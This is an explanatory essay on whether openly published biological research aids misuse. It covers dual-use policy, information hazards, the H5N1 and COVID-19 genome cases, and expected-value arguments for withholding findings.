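# Published Biological Research and the Risk of Misuse: The Debate over Open Sources

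## What open biological literature is and why it raises a security question

Open biological literature is life-science research that anyone can read: journal articles, manuscripts researchers post online, datasets, computer code and laboratory instructions. Scientists publish so that others can check their results and build on them, and medicine, farming and public health draw on what they publish. A small share of the same material could also help someone who wants to cause disease on purpose. Since 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, scientists, journal editors and governments have argued over how much this material would help such a person and whether anyone should restrict it.

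The debate over open sources is mainly about biosecurity, which means keeping dangerous materials and information from people who would misuse them. The related field of biosafety deals with accidents, such as a laboratory worker catching the infection under study. The same experiment can raise both concerns.

### How a result becomes public

A research group normally discusses a finding in seminars, at conferences and in messages to colleagues well before it appears in print. It then sends a manuscript to a journal, where an editor asks other specialists to judge the work (peer review) and decides whether to publish it. Many biologists now post the manuscript online before peer review, as a preprint. Preprint websites differ in how far they screen papers. Data and code often go to repositories, which are online archives separate from the journal. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith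 and Sandbrink, 2022) also describes archives for laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for a procedure, sometimes with video.

Researchers have strong reasons to use these routes. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) notes that funders increasingly require scientists to put their data in the public domain, and that universities seldom grant tenure for withheld papers. A scientist who does not publish also gives up most of the credit for the work.

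The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), a review by the main scientific advisory body in the United States, describes how access to research has changed. Results used to appear mainly in printed journals, and a reader needed a subscription or a library that had one. Journals kept the subscription requirement when they first put their articles online. Open access publishing, which lets anyone read an article legally and for free, then removed it for much of the literature, and preprints bypassed it. Shadow libraries, websites that offer free papers and books without the copyright holders' permission, can supply articles that publishers still sell. A person with an internet connection and no university post can now read a great deal that once required a visit to a research library.

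Journal editors have become less able to control the spread of risky research. In 2004, a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink warned that much of a study may already have spread through meetings and professional contacts by the time a journal receives it, a warning the National Academies quoted again in 2017. The committee still thought review at publication was worthwhile, because formal publication reached the most readers. Preprints weaken that argument, since a paper can now be available worldwide before any editor sees it. In 2016, Inder Verma of the journal *PNAS* asked the National Academies what anyone should do about material that is public before outside reviewers see it.

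### Dual-use research and its narrower categories

The phrase "dual use" comes from policy on technologies with both civilian and military applications. Nuclear physics was the classic case, and during the Cold War the United States and its allies used export controls to keep such technologies from the Soviet Union. In biology, concern shifted towards terrorists in the late 1990s, and especially after the anthrax letters. Dual-use research now means research that scientists do for good ends but whose results someone could also use to cause harm. For example, a study of why door locks fail could help burglars choose doors as well as help manufacturers build better locks.

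Almost all life-science research is dual-use in the loose sense that it could be used for good or harm. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the government set up in 2005 to advise it on such work, therefore defined a narrower category called dual-use research of concern (DURC). According to the National Academies, this category covers research whose results could reasonably be expected to be directly misapplied by others to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or equipment. By analogy, a general study of how locks fail would be dual-use, while one that produced a master key to the most popular brand would also be of concern.

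In 2012, the US government began requiring extra oversight of dual use research of concern (DURC). The early rules applied only to government-funded work that involved one of 15 listed agents or toxins and one of seven listed kinds of experiment. Several speakers told the National Academies that the lists covered some work that worried nobody and left out some work that people did worry about.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, such as making baker's yeast raise dough faster. The disputed kind makes a pathogen, or disease-causing organism, more dangerous. The American Society for Microbiology says that gain-of-function work has helped vaccine and cancer research, and that experiments raising safety concerns are "an extremely small subset", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*.

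US policy now centres on that disputed kind of research. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaced the DURC rules and bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Broadly, this is work that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could have serious consequences for society. DURC is therefore now a historical category in US policy, though much of the writing on open publication uses the term.

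The 2026 policy mostly governs which research gets funded. It tells research institutions to avoid releasing information that compromises national security, but only suggests that journal editors consider stricter review for some manuscripts. ASPR, the preparedness agency within the US health department, describes the policy as "not intended to impede" scientists from publishing basic or applied research.

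### What a publication can contain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the general term for the problem, "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. One of Bostrom's examples is a burglar who knows where a household keeps its money and when the owners will be home. A neighbour who waters the plants could know the same facts without posing a risk.

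A scientific publication can contain the news that something is possible, an account of how the researchers did it, and data or code that others can reuse. Each raises a different security question.

Bostrom argues that a well-prepared reader may need to know only that something is possible, which a headline can convey. Once people know that a nuclear bomb works, for example, a capable physicist knows that trying to build one need not be a waste of effort. Such news helps skilled readers most, because they can work out the rest. An editor cannot remove it by cutting the methods section, and nobody can recall it after publication. Drawing attention to old news can also do damage, because a person looking for ways to cause harm has countless options, and public alarm about one of them shortens the search. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Attempts at suppression carry the same hazard,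 since people who notice an effort to hide a finding learn that it is worth having.

A paper's description of its methods lets other scientists repeat the work and catch mistakes. How much it would help a wrongdoer depends on what that person can already do. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn through practice or from a teacher, not from written instructions. Anyone can read a bread recipe, for example, but learning how well-kneaded dough should feel takes practice or someone to show you. A detailed method may therefore be of little use to a beginner. Smith and Sandbrink caution that very full protocols, written so that newcomers can follow them, may reduce the amount of tacit knowledge a reader needs. When a journal redacts a paper, it publishes the conclusions but leaves out the details needed to repeat the work. Redaction was at issue in the dispute that began in 2011 over two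 papers on H5N1 bird flu. It also prevents honest colleagues from checking the result, and it protects nobody if the missing details are easy to find or work out.

Data and code are different again because readers can use them without understanding how they were produced. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), the historian Alex Wellerstein said that with most technologies someone has to turn written information into practice, whereas the code of a computer virus is already the finished technology. Biological data and code fall between these cases, because a computer can process them immediately but a physical result still takes laboratory work. Smith and Sandbrink add that better software lets people do more with a given dataset, so the risk from a file can grow after its release.

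Data and code are also easier to restrict than an article, because they often sit in separate repositories where a custodian can limit access while the paper stays open. Medical research has restricted data this way for years. Scientists who want to use the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a British database of patient records from general practice, must pass a screening and submit a study plan for review. Under this approach, called controlled access, sensitive data or tools go only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. A 2026 proposal for five Biosecurity Data Levels would apply controlled access to biological datasets.

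How much danger any of this material adds depends on its counterfactual availability, meaning whether a reader could have got the same information elsewhere if the source had not existed. Taking down the timetable at one bus stop, for example, withholds little from passengers who can look it up on their phones. Under Lewis and colleagues' test, information is a serious hazard only if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm that widely available sources already give.

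The argument that information is "already out there" does not always settle the matter. Publishing an easy discovery gives little to a few highly capable adversaries, who would probably make it on their own, but it removes an obstacle for a large number of less capable ones, who might never make it. The same paper can thus be nearly harmless for one kind of reader to have and risky for another, and much of the disagreement over particular papers comes from people picturing different readers.

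### The contrast with nuclear physics

People who favour restricting biological information often point to nuclear physics, where the United States has restricted information for eight decades. In early 1940, a committee of American scientists began looking at ways to limit publication on nuclear fission, and it secured the cooperation of US journals once the country was at war, according to a CIA article on intelligence and the life sciences. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* then put secrecy into law by creating a category of "restricted data", covering all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the new Atomic Energy Commission judged safe to publish. Anyone who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death.

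Nuclear weapons information was thus secret by default, and publishing it required a decision. According to a Physics World review of Wellerstein's history of the subject, he observes that the wording allowed officials to treat such information as "born secret", no matter who produced it. Biology has the opposite default. Under a 1985 presidential directive, federally funded fundamental research stays unrestricted as far as possible, and the government must classify a project if it wants to keep the results secret.

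The 1946 Act also required a licence to transfer uranium, thorium and other source materials. Someone who had learned the physics of a bomb still had to obtain the material to make one. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, the 2004 report of the Fink committee, judged this second barrier at least as important as the first and much harder to overcome. Producing weapons-grade material takes industrial facilities, and up to that time every country with nuclear weapons had needed a state programme to get them.

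The 2004 report put cryptography at the other extreme, because a cryptographer can work with pencil and paper or an ordinary computer. It placed biology between the two. Developing biological weapons has its own technical difficulties, but it does not necessarily require huge investment or specialised facilities. Governments also cannot restrict only the military part of the subject, because the science behind civilian uses is essentially the same. US law requires laboratories that hold certain dangerous organisms to register, but biology has no close equivalent of enriched uranium, a single scarce material whose control would block most attempts to make a weapon.

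The biological literature is also much larger than the cryptographic literature. In the early 2000s the leading cryptography journal published about 20 papers a year, and many cryptographers voluntarily showed their work to the National Security Agency, the US code-breaking service, before publication. The American Society for Microbiology alone published 6,000 papers a year, and some estimates put the number of life-science journals worldwide at 10,000 to 20,000. Biologists also had little experience dealing with security agencies. The National Academies concluded that screening such a large and scattered literature would be daunting, even if only a tiny fraction of it caused concern.

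It is unclear how much secrecy achieved even in the nuclear case. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that access to written information has rarely been the reason states succeeded or failed in getting the bomb. Cost, politics, treaties and sabotage mattered more. Wellerstein thinks the best argument for secrecy is that it may slow a country down and give diplomacy more time, which is reasonable but hard to prove. The lesson for biology is uncertain. Written information may matter just as little there because skill is the real obstacle, or it may matter more because would-be attackers face fewer other obstacles.

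### Four positions

Four broad positions have formed on what to do about open biological literature:

- Supporters of open publication hold that scientists find errors and build defences faster when everyone can read the results, so that restrictions usually cost more safety than they buy.
- Supporters of withholding accept openness as the rule but would keep back, or publish only in part, a small class of findings whose misuse could be catastrophic.
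- A more sceptical group holds that published information is not the main barrier to an attack, because skill, materials and organisation are much harder to come by than papers.
- Supporters of controlled access would leave most articles open but give the riskiest data and tools only to vetted users, and would keep some of that data out of the material on which developers train AI models.

Many people hold more than one of these views. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether people who planned attacks learned anything important from published research, how far someone without training can get with free sources, with or without help from an AI model, and whether a journal or a government can still hold a paper back once drafts and conference talks have circulated. The National Academies observe that people can name the outcome they fear from a given paper but cannot attach a probability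 to it, which leaves them to decide how much useful research to give up for a reduction in risk that nobody can measure. Even if people agreed on the facts, they would still disagree about that tradeoff and about who should decide it, and the law on who decides differs between countries.

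## The case for publishing openly

Supporters of open publication argue that many people use biological research to prevent and treat disease and very few want to use it to cause harm, so they expect most published results to help defenders more than attackers. Some of them valued free access well before the bird flu dispute. The founders of *Virology Journal*, which put its articles online for free, wrote in *Virology on the Internet* (2004) that open access would bring authors the widest possible audience.

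The debate intensified in December 2011, when the US advisory board NSABB recommended that *Nature* and *Science* leave details out of the two H5N1 bird flu papers. The virologist Peter Palese replied in *Nature* that controlling who could see information about the mutations was "unacceptable" (Palese (2012), *Don't censor life-saving science*). Philip Campbell, *Nature*'s editor, told the National Academies that the journal's editors had decided in 2012, as a general policy, not to redact key findings or send them only to selected readers.

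### How many people need the details

Restricted circulation is practical only if few people need the material. The Dutch team behind one of the H5N1 papers believed that more than 100 laboratories and perhaps 1,000 scientists needed to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. The editors of the *New York Times* thought that was far too many people to share the details with, according to *N.Y. Times: H5N1 ferret research should not have been done*, a post on the blog virology.ws.

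The two sides thus drew opposite conclusions from the same estimate, which came from scientists who wanted to publish. Counting defenders and attackers cannot settle the matter, because one attacker's large gain may outweigh the small gains of a thousand defenders. The claim about numbers therefore depends on evidence that defenders do something valuable with what they read, and the best evidence comes from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic.

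### The coronavirus genome in January 2020

Laboratories use a virus's genome, its complete genetic sequence, to design tests for the virus, and vaccine developers can begin work from the same sequence.

Several Chinese laboratories had the genome of the new coronavirus before the rest of the world did. An Associated Press investigation in the Los Angeles Times, *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), found that a private company had pieced together most of it by 27 December 2019. A team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had all of it by 2 January. China's National Health Commission then issued a confidential notice forbidding laboratories to publish about the virus without permission. Commission officials later said they had wanted to prevent an accidental release of the unknown pathogen and have four state laboratories identify it at the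 same time. By 5 January, two more government laboratories and a Shanghai group under Zhang Yongzhen had also decoded the genome.

Meanwhile, airport officials in Thailand had stopped a sick traveller from Wuhan. Scientists at Chulalongkorn University soon worked out that she had a new coronavirus, but they had no sequence from China to match it against.

Zhang's group published without permission. Edward Holmes, a virologist at the University of Sydney, posted the sequence for the group on virological.org, a website where researchers exchange information about pathogens. The note, *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome* (Holmes, 2020), is dated 10 January, though most accounts give 11 January. Three Chinese state institutions released their own sequences on 12 January. The authorities penalized Zhang for the work by closing the laboratory, though accounts differ on when. Think Global Health reports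 that they closed it for "rectification" the day after the sequence appeared, while a later Associated Press investigation, *Toxic*, on ABC News, dates the closure order to 6 January.

Other scientists used the sequence at once:

- On 13 January, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the company Moderna settled the sequence for their vaccine, according to a press release in Pharma's Almanac (2020).
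- On the same day, the World Health Organization published the first protocol for a laboratory test, and Thailand reported the first confirmed case outside China, as the WHO timeline records.
- On 16 March, NIH (2020) announced that the first human trial of the vaccine had begun. By NIH's own count, this was 66 days after the genome became available.

This is strong evidence that sharing can speed up a defence, but the harm done by the earlier delay is harder to estimate. According to Chinese figures compiled afterwards, the outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January. Nobody knows how much of that growth an earlier release of the genome would have prevented, and China also held back detailed patient data for at least two weeks after the genome was published.

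Besides the ban on publishing, an incomplete database submission kept one copy of the genome from the public. On 28 December, the Beijing virologist Lili Ren sent a nearly complete sequence to GenBank, a public database that NIH runs, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China's Lack of COVID-19 Transparency*. GenBank told Ren that the submission needed more annotation, and Ren never resubmitted it, according to Firstpost. Jesse Bloom, a virus expert in Seattle, told reporters that work on prototype vaccines could probably have started two weeks earlier if the sequence had been available, The San Juan Daily Star reported.

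The vaccine's rapid development also depended on older work. NIH's researchers had studied the SARS virus in the 2000s and adapted an existing design. *Virology in Peril and the Greater Risk To Science* (Imperiale, Casadevall and colleagues, 2022) credits decades of basic research with leaving "a wealth of knowledge on the shelf". Supporters of openness can cite this too, because nobody doing that research could have known which parts a future vaccine would need.

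The genome released in January 2020 described a virus that was already infecting people, so publishing it added little to the danger. That experience is weaker evidence for publishing the full details of a laboratory finding about a virus that does not exist in nature. Whether tiers of access to biological data would have slowed the response depends on the tier such a genome would have been assigned to.

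### Checking results and seeing the work

Supporters also argue that scientists can find errors only when they can see how their colleagues reached a result. Campbell told the National Academies that redacting key data or methods makes peer review and follow-up research impossible, and that a field becomes less reliable if nobody tries to repeat its results.

The H5N1 dispute tests this argument. In early 2012, the NSABB reviewed revised versions of both papers, with more information about how readily the altered viruses spread, and reversed its advice, recommending full publication. According to *One Study, Two Paths* (2012), its members now agreed that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. Incomplete information had led the board to overestimate the risk, but it corrected itself by reading unpublished manuscripts. The episode shows that reviewers need the full details,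 but not that everyone does.

Open publication is also supposed to let the public see risky work. Secrecy has damaged the search for the origin of COVID-19. The Associated Press found that the Chinese government froze meaningful efforts to trace the virus from the first weeks of the outbreak. Officials disinfected the Wuhan market before anyone had collected samples. The government also ran a secret investigation of the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Gao Fu, then head of China's Centre for Disease Control, said it found no wrongdoing, but that even he had not seen further details. Mark Woolhouse, an outbreak expert at the University of Edinburgh, said the question of where the virus came from "may never be definitively answered".

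The United States has a milder version of the problem. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *High Risk Research* (GAO, 2026) that the health department should tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces the risks of research that modifies potential pandemic pathogens.

Both examples concern government records and decisions, though, and a journal could print every paper in full without revealing any of them. Publication is also a late form of oversight. In Scientific American's *Experts Weigh In on Bird Flu Research*, the science writer Carl Zimmer argued that the debate about the danger of the H5N1 studies should have happened when the researchers applied for grants, because the applications already showed what they might produce. The public needs openness at the funding stage to learn about risky experiments in time to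 object, and free access to the finished paper does not provide that.

### Scientists in poorer countries

Restrictions on information can hurt countries most when they have the disease but little say over the rules. In *We Will Speak for You*, Ed Rybicki, a virologist in South Africa, made this complaint about the H5N1 redactions (Rybicki, 2012). Scientists in countries where the virus was endemic, such as Indonesia and Vietnam, could use the results immediately to improve their surveillance, while in western Europe and the United States, where the virus was absent, the interest was academic. Yet an American board had decided what everyone could read, even though researchers had done at least half the work outside the United States. Rybicki called this "scientific imperialism" and noted that nobody had assured developing countries that they would receive the missing details soon.

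That worry proved partly justified. Ken Berns, a member of the NSABB, said afterwards that one reason the board reversed its position was that redaction was unworkable. He said there was no good international mechanism for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. Campbell had raised the same practical questions about who would hold the data, who would choose the readers, and how a university could keep the material confidential.

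The Thai scientists faced a comparable problem in January 2020. They had the skill to recognise a new coronavirus and lacked only the information that Chinese laboratories were holding. But this argument is mainly about unequal access, and a system that reliably gave the details to laboratories in Jakarta and Hanoi as well as Atlanta would answer much of Rybicki's complaint without publishing everything. No such system existed in 2012. The benefit Rybicki described was also still a forecast, because nobody had yet shown how much the H5N1 findings would improve surveillance.

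### Do narrow restrictions stay narrow?

Critics can accept nearly all of this and still want some information withheld. The NSABB asked the journals to redact the H5N1 papers, not suppress them. Paul Keim, who chaired the board, defended the request, saying "the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous", according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. The general benefits of openness do not show that every detail of every paper should be public.

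The most serious objection to openness is that the examples that best support sharing do not involve the details critics want to withhold. Supporters reply that small restrictions usually grow. Vincent Racaniello, a microbiologist at Columbia University, warned in *Science Should Be in the Public Domain* (Racaniello, 2012) that redacting the H5N1 papers could set a precedent and make it easier to impose highly restrictive rules on research and publication.

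Ten years later, Imperiale and colleagues thought that something similar had happened. They wrote that a scholarly debate about a few H5N1 experiments had grown to include almost all experiments that genetically alter respiratory pathogens. They expected synthetic biology and other fields to face the same scrutiny, and possibly all of biology in the end. Two of them, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, had served on the NSABB for nine years. Imperiale accepted that some limits on openness might be reasonable. In 2017, he had suggested to the National Academies that temporarily slowing access to dangerous information was an alternative to releasing it freely at once.

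US rules have also widened. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the July 2026 policy replaced the older rules' limited list of agents with an approach based on the potential consequences of the research. The policy also directs a group of federal agencies to explore ways of managing the risks of privately funded research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

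Some virologists fear that the government will also punish work it once approved. In *Protecting strength and integrity in virology* (Bieniasz, Rice and colleagues, 2026), three scientific societies protested the health department's effort to bar the coronavirus researcher Ralph Baric from federal funding. They said that NIH had approved Baric's studies and that they knew of no evidence that the studies had broken the rules in force at the time.

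This evidence that restrictions spread is stronger for doing research than for publishing it. *Nature* sought technical assessments of six papers with dual-use concerns in 2015 and 2016, and Campbell said that it rejected none of them because of the risk. That would be surprising if the H5N1 case had led to routine censorship. The wider US rules are also hard to attribute to a precedent from 2012, because a pandemic and a bitter argument about its origin came in between. Some of the widening may also just fill gaps in the old lists.

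Even a restriction that does not spread can affect scientists if they cannot tell in advance whether it will apply to them. Campbell worried that delay and uncertainty over publication would discourage young researchers from entering the field. Zimmer thought that fewer people would study dangerous new viruses if they might be unable to publish after years of work. Both were making predictions, and neither gave figures.

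### The 2026 dispute over preparedness

The US policy of July 2026 revived the argument and extended it from papers to experiments. Like supporters of open publication, the policy's critics argue that a country defends itself against disease by learning about pathogens. A vaccine developer cannot use a result that a journal withholds or one from an experiment that was never done.

The American Society for Microbiology responded on 29 July. It supported "robust" oversight but said the policy's definitions were broad, its penalties high and the difference between "dangerous" and "potential dangerous" gain-of-function research unclear. It warned that the resulting ban would "inhibit national preparedness" for infectious disease (ASM (2026)). Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on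 research to detect, prevent and treat illness.

Hospital infection control specialists raised similar objections in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Shahbaz Salehi, infection prevention director at a California hospital, said that ending the funding completely "undermines our primary defense". Brenna Doran, a consultant, asked what gap in existing safeguards another oversight committee would fill. But Vangie Dennis, another consultant, said that the decision reflected an emphasis on reducing risk while continuing to support research.

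The government denies that it has sacrificed preparedness. The NIH director said in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the prohibited work could "significantly endanger American lives". The policy does not ban developing vaccines and other medical countermeasures, and the health department has promised to keep funding them. Critics answer that the policy's broad wording will deter researchers from useful work that it technically allows. They made these predictions months before the policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, so they had no results to cite.

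Much therefore depends on how useful the disputed experiments have been. The Government Accountability Office found that the experiments had helped scientists understand how pathogens infect people, spread and cause disease. In *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum and colleagues, 2023), 156 virologists defended gain-of-function methods and called for a calmer debate. David Bahry, a biologist at Carleton University, replied in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* (Bahry, 2023) that the riskiest gain-of-function experiments had brought fewer benefits than the virologists implied, and that playing down a possible laboratory origin of COVID-19 was itself damaging public trust in science.

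## The case for withholding a small class of findings

Supporters of withholding argue that misuse of a few findings could kill so many people that even a small chance of it outweighs the value of publishing every detail. They describe this class as very small. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio for testing which biological requests AI models refuse, is designed to isolate the "tiny fraction" of information that could lead to catastrophe and leave the rest accessible. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) reports that only three of 16,000 manuscripts sent to the American Society for Microbiology's journals went to extra biosecurity review. The Nature Publishing Group identified 28 papers with dual-use potential among 74,000 biological submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none of them for that reason. These counts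 may understate the problem, because over the same years many scientific bodies complained that researchers were largely unaware of how others could misuse their work.

### Bostrom's classification

Bostrom first sorts information hazards by how the information is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specific content, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to facts that are already public. The other three matter less for scientific papers. A template hazard is the risk that people copy a bad example, a signalling hazard is the risk that an act reveals something about the person who performs it, and an evocation hazard is the risk that vivid wording stirs up a state of mind that a dry account would not.

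Bostrom also sorts hazards by the harm they do. Two kinds are relevant here, the enemy hazard, where information makes an opponent stronger, and the development hazard, where progress in a whole field gives many people new destructive abilities. Withholding a paper can at best reduce the enemy hazard. It does little about the development hazard, because no single paper produces it.

Bostrom classifies information hazards without arguing for secrecy. He writes that the best response to a hazard is often to ignore it, because society may invest too little in knowledge even when the dangers are taken into account. He warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He also notes that people who want less of some kind of information can spend less on discovering it instead of suppressing it.

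### Why rules for materials fit information badly

Biosecurity rules developed around physical things. A government can list dangerous organisms, register the laboratories that hold them and check who goes in. Lewis and colleagues argue that this approach works poorly for information.

A list of findings to withhold needs a clear boundary, which biological information lacks. A study of how a common medicine works could help someone make it ineffective, while an alarming result may do good by prompting governments to prepare. New findings also build on published ones, so the dangerous part of a paper may be a small addition to a large body of open work. Lewis and colleagues found it easy to imagine hazardous work that the lists in the old US rules would miss. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, compared reliance on such lists to "searching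 under the lamppost".

The danger also depends on who reads the research, which no list of organisms can capture. The people who produce hazardous information usually do not want to misuse it and may not be able to. Background checks on laboratory staff therefore miss most of the problem, because a trustworthy scientist can create the hazard by publishing.

Governments have few tools for the cases in between. Lewis and colleagues name security classification and export control, and note that critics have called both inappropriate for biology. The July 2026 policy addresses part of the critics' complaint by switching from lists to likely consequences, but consequences are harder for reviewers to judge than a list is to check.

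### Three proposals

Lewis and colleagues first propose that scientists and funders judge the hazard before the work starts. Besides their test of what a result adds to widely available sources, they offer some rules of thumb. Many harmful projects need several pieces of knowledge, and the most dangerous one to publish is the one that is hardest to find, which may be a practical technique rather than an experimental result. Information also deserves extra suspicion if it can substitute for something attackers are short of, such as money or skill. Reviewers should also consider whether a result that nobody can exploit today may become usable once a technique gets cheaper.

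Their second proposal is to specify whom the information would help, and by how much. They compare the worst cases of two disputed findings. The first is a newly reported toxin, which they think might be used as a weapon of terror but would not cause a global catastrophe, because earlier weapons programmes found toxins hard to use on a large scale. They therefore lean towards at least limited disclosure. The second is the 2001 mousepox paper, which raised the fear of a smallpox virus that vaccines could not stop. They want a stronger justification for publishing in that case.

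Finally, Lewis and colleagues propose disclosing a finding in whatever way most disadvantages attackers relative to defenders. A custodian could check who is asking for the details. A researcher could report a result without drawing attention to how others might misuse it, or write it up in language mainly specialists will follow. They admit that these measures have drawbacks and may become less effective as science becomes easier for outsiders to read.

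The choice is harder when disclosing a finding helps against one threat but worsens another. In the H5N1 case, Lewis and colleagues count nature among the "bad actors". Publishing the mutations might help someone who wanted to start a pandemic, but keeping them secret would make it harder to spot a natural one.

### Weighing benefit against expected harm

Lewis and colleagues give no formula, but their tests fit a simple rule based on expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. The rule is to publish if

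**B > c × p × H**

Here B is the benefit of publication, H is the harm if someone misuses the finding, p is the chance of misuse that publication would add if everything in the paper were new, and c is the share of the paper's information that is not already available elsewhere. If all of the information is available elsewhere, c is zero and withholding the paper achieves nothing.

A hypothetical finding would save 500 lives through better treatment but could kill 10 million people if someone misused it. Half of the information is already available, so c is 0.5.

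| Added chance of misuse (p) | Expected deaths (c × p × H) | Result when B is 500 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | Publish |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | The two sides are equal |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | Withhold |

The break-even probability is B / (c × H), or 1 in 10,000 in this case. Two people who agree on the benefit, the harm and the availability of the information can still reach opposite conclusions if one thinks misuse is ten times as likely as the other does.

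If a project needs ten pieces of knowledge and nine are public, a paper that supplies the tenth may remove the last obstacle. The share c for that paper should then be close to 1, even if most of its text repeats what others have published.

The rule can also give a different result when the alternative to full publication is redaction. Suppose a shortened version of the same paper would still save 470 lives and would remove all the risk. Including the missing details would then save only 30 more lives. At a probability of 1 in 100,000, it would also cause an expected 50 deaths, so redaction is better than full publication even though full publication is better than publishing nothing. Much of the case for withholding depends on this comparison, which fails if defenders need exactly the details that the editor removes.

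Nobody can measure p, because no one has a record of many similar papers, some published and some withheld, from which to count the attacks that followed. Experts disagree widely even about the total risk from all sources. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. One paper's contribution to that total must be even harder to estimate.

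The forecasters' answers moved closer together after they saw the results of a laboratory trial and each other's predictions. So evidence can reduce the disagreement, though a group can also converge on a wrong number.

Some researchers have tried to calculate the expected harm. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. It estimates that if AI systems let many more science graduates plan an attack and do the necessary laboratory work, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. The calculation makes the assumptions easy to challenge, but the inputs are still judgements.

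The benefit of research is also uncertain, since, as Imperiale and Casadevall point out, nobody can measure its value at the time scientists do it. They would let the importance of the scientific question determine how much risk is acceptable. Reviewers know how to assess that importance, but doing so does not show how large the risk is.

Lewis and colleagues think that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose p in the example is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The expected loss is then either 5,000 or 50 lives, an average of 2,525, well above the benefit of 500. But the benefit may be just as uncertain. If the finding is equally likely to save 5,000 lives or 50, its average benefit is also 2,525, and expected harm and benefit are equal again. Uncertainty favours withholding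 only when the harm could exceed its best estimate by more than the benefit could. That is plausible for research on a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, but much less so for most other research.

Any estimate can also go out of date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If the experts are right about the effect, papers that were safe to publish ten years ago may now be more dangerous.

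### Whether a public warning helps attackers

People who warn about a danger also tell potential attackers about it. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples. When countries publicly renounced the use of biological weapons in the 1925 Geneva Protocol, Japan inferred that Western powers thought such weapons useful and developed its own. Al-Qaeda began a biological programme after hearing American fears of bioterrorism, an influence usually traced to a 1999 memo.

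In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), MIT biologist Esvelt argues that each reference to hazardous material in a scientific paper makes that material a little easier to find, even if it is already public. One author's citation does almost no damage, but many authors' citations together can put dangerous details within everyone's reach. Esvelt deliberately left the citations out of a paragraph on the subject.

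Biosecurity specialists disagree about how much this matters. *Anonymous answers*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, presents the views of eleven experts from government, foundations, universities and companies. The organisation chose people it considered trustworthy and established, so the answers show a range of opinion but not how common each view is.

The most cautious expert wanted to disclose threats publicly only when there was no other way to reach the people who needed to know. The expert recalled that in the early 1940s even the possibility of an atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded secrets. Another was irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write a second one explaining how to misuse it, instead of "leaving it as an exercise for the reader". A third would first ask whether the listener could act on the information and be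 discreet.

Others thought the fear of informing attackers was exaggerated. One argued that an adversary skilled enough to exploit a new finding could already read the literature, and that an unskilled one would gain little from the idea. Another thought that exciting stories about garage-built superweapons were more likely to inspire an attacker than an honest account of the expense, the delays and the chance of getting caught, so fuller public discussion could discourage people.

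The experts who favoured openness also worried about what secrecy does to their own field. One found it surprisingly hard to learn what problem everyone was trying to solve when entering biosecurity. Another said that a few people had gained a great deal of influence by holding information that others could not check. This expert had been able to check their reasoning on other subjects, and said "their error rate is not low enough" to justify such trust. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing for the effective altruism community, similarly complain that people can end a discussion by crying "Info hazard!" without having to give a reason.

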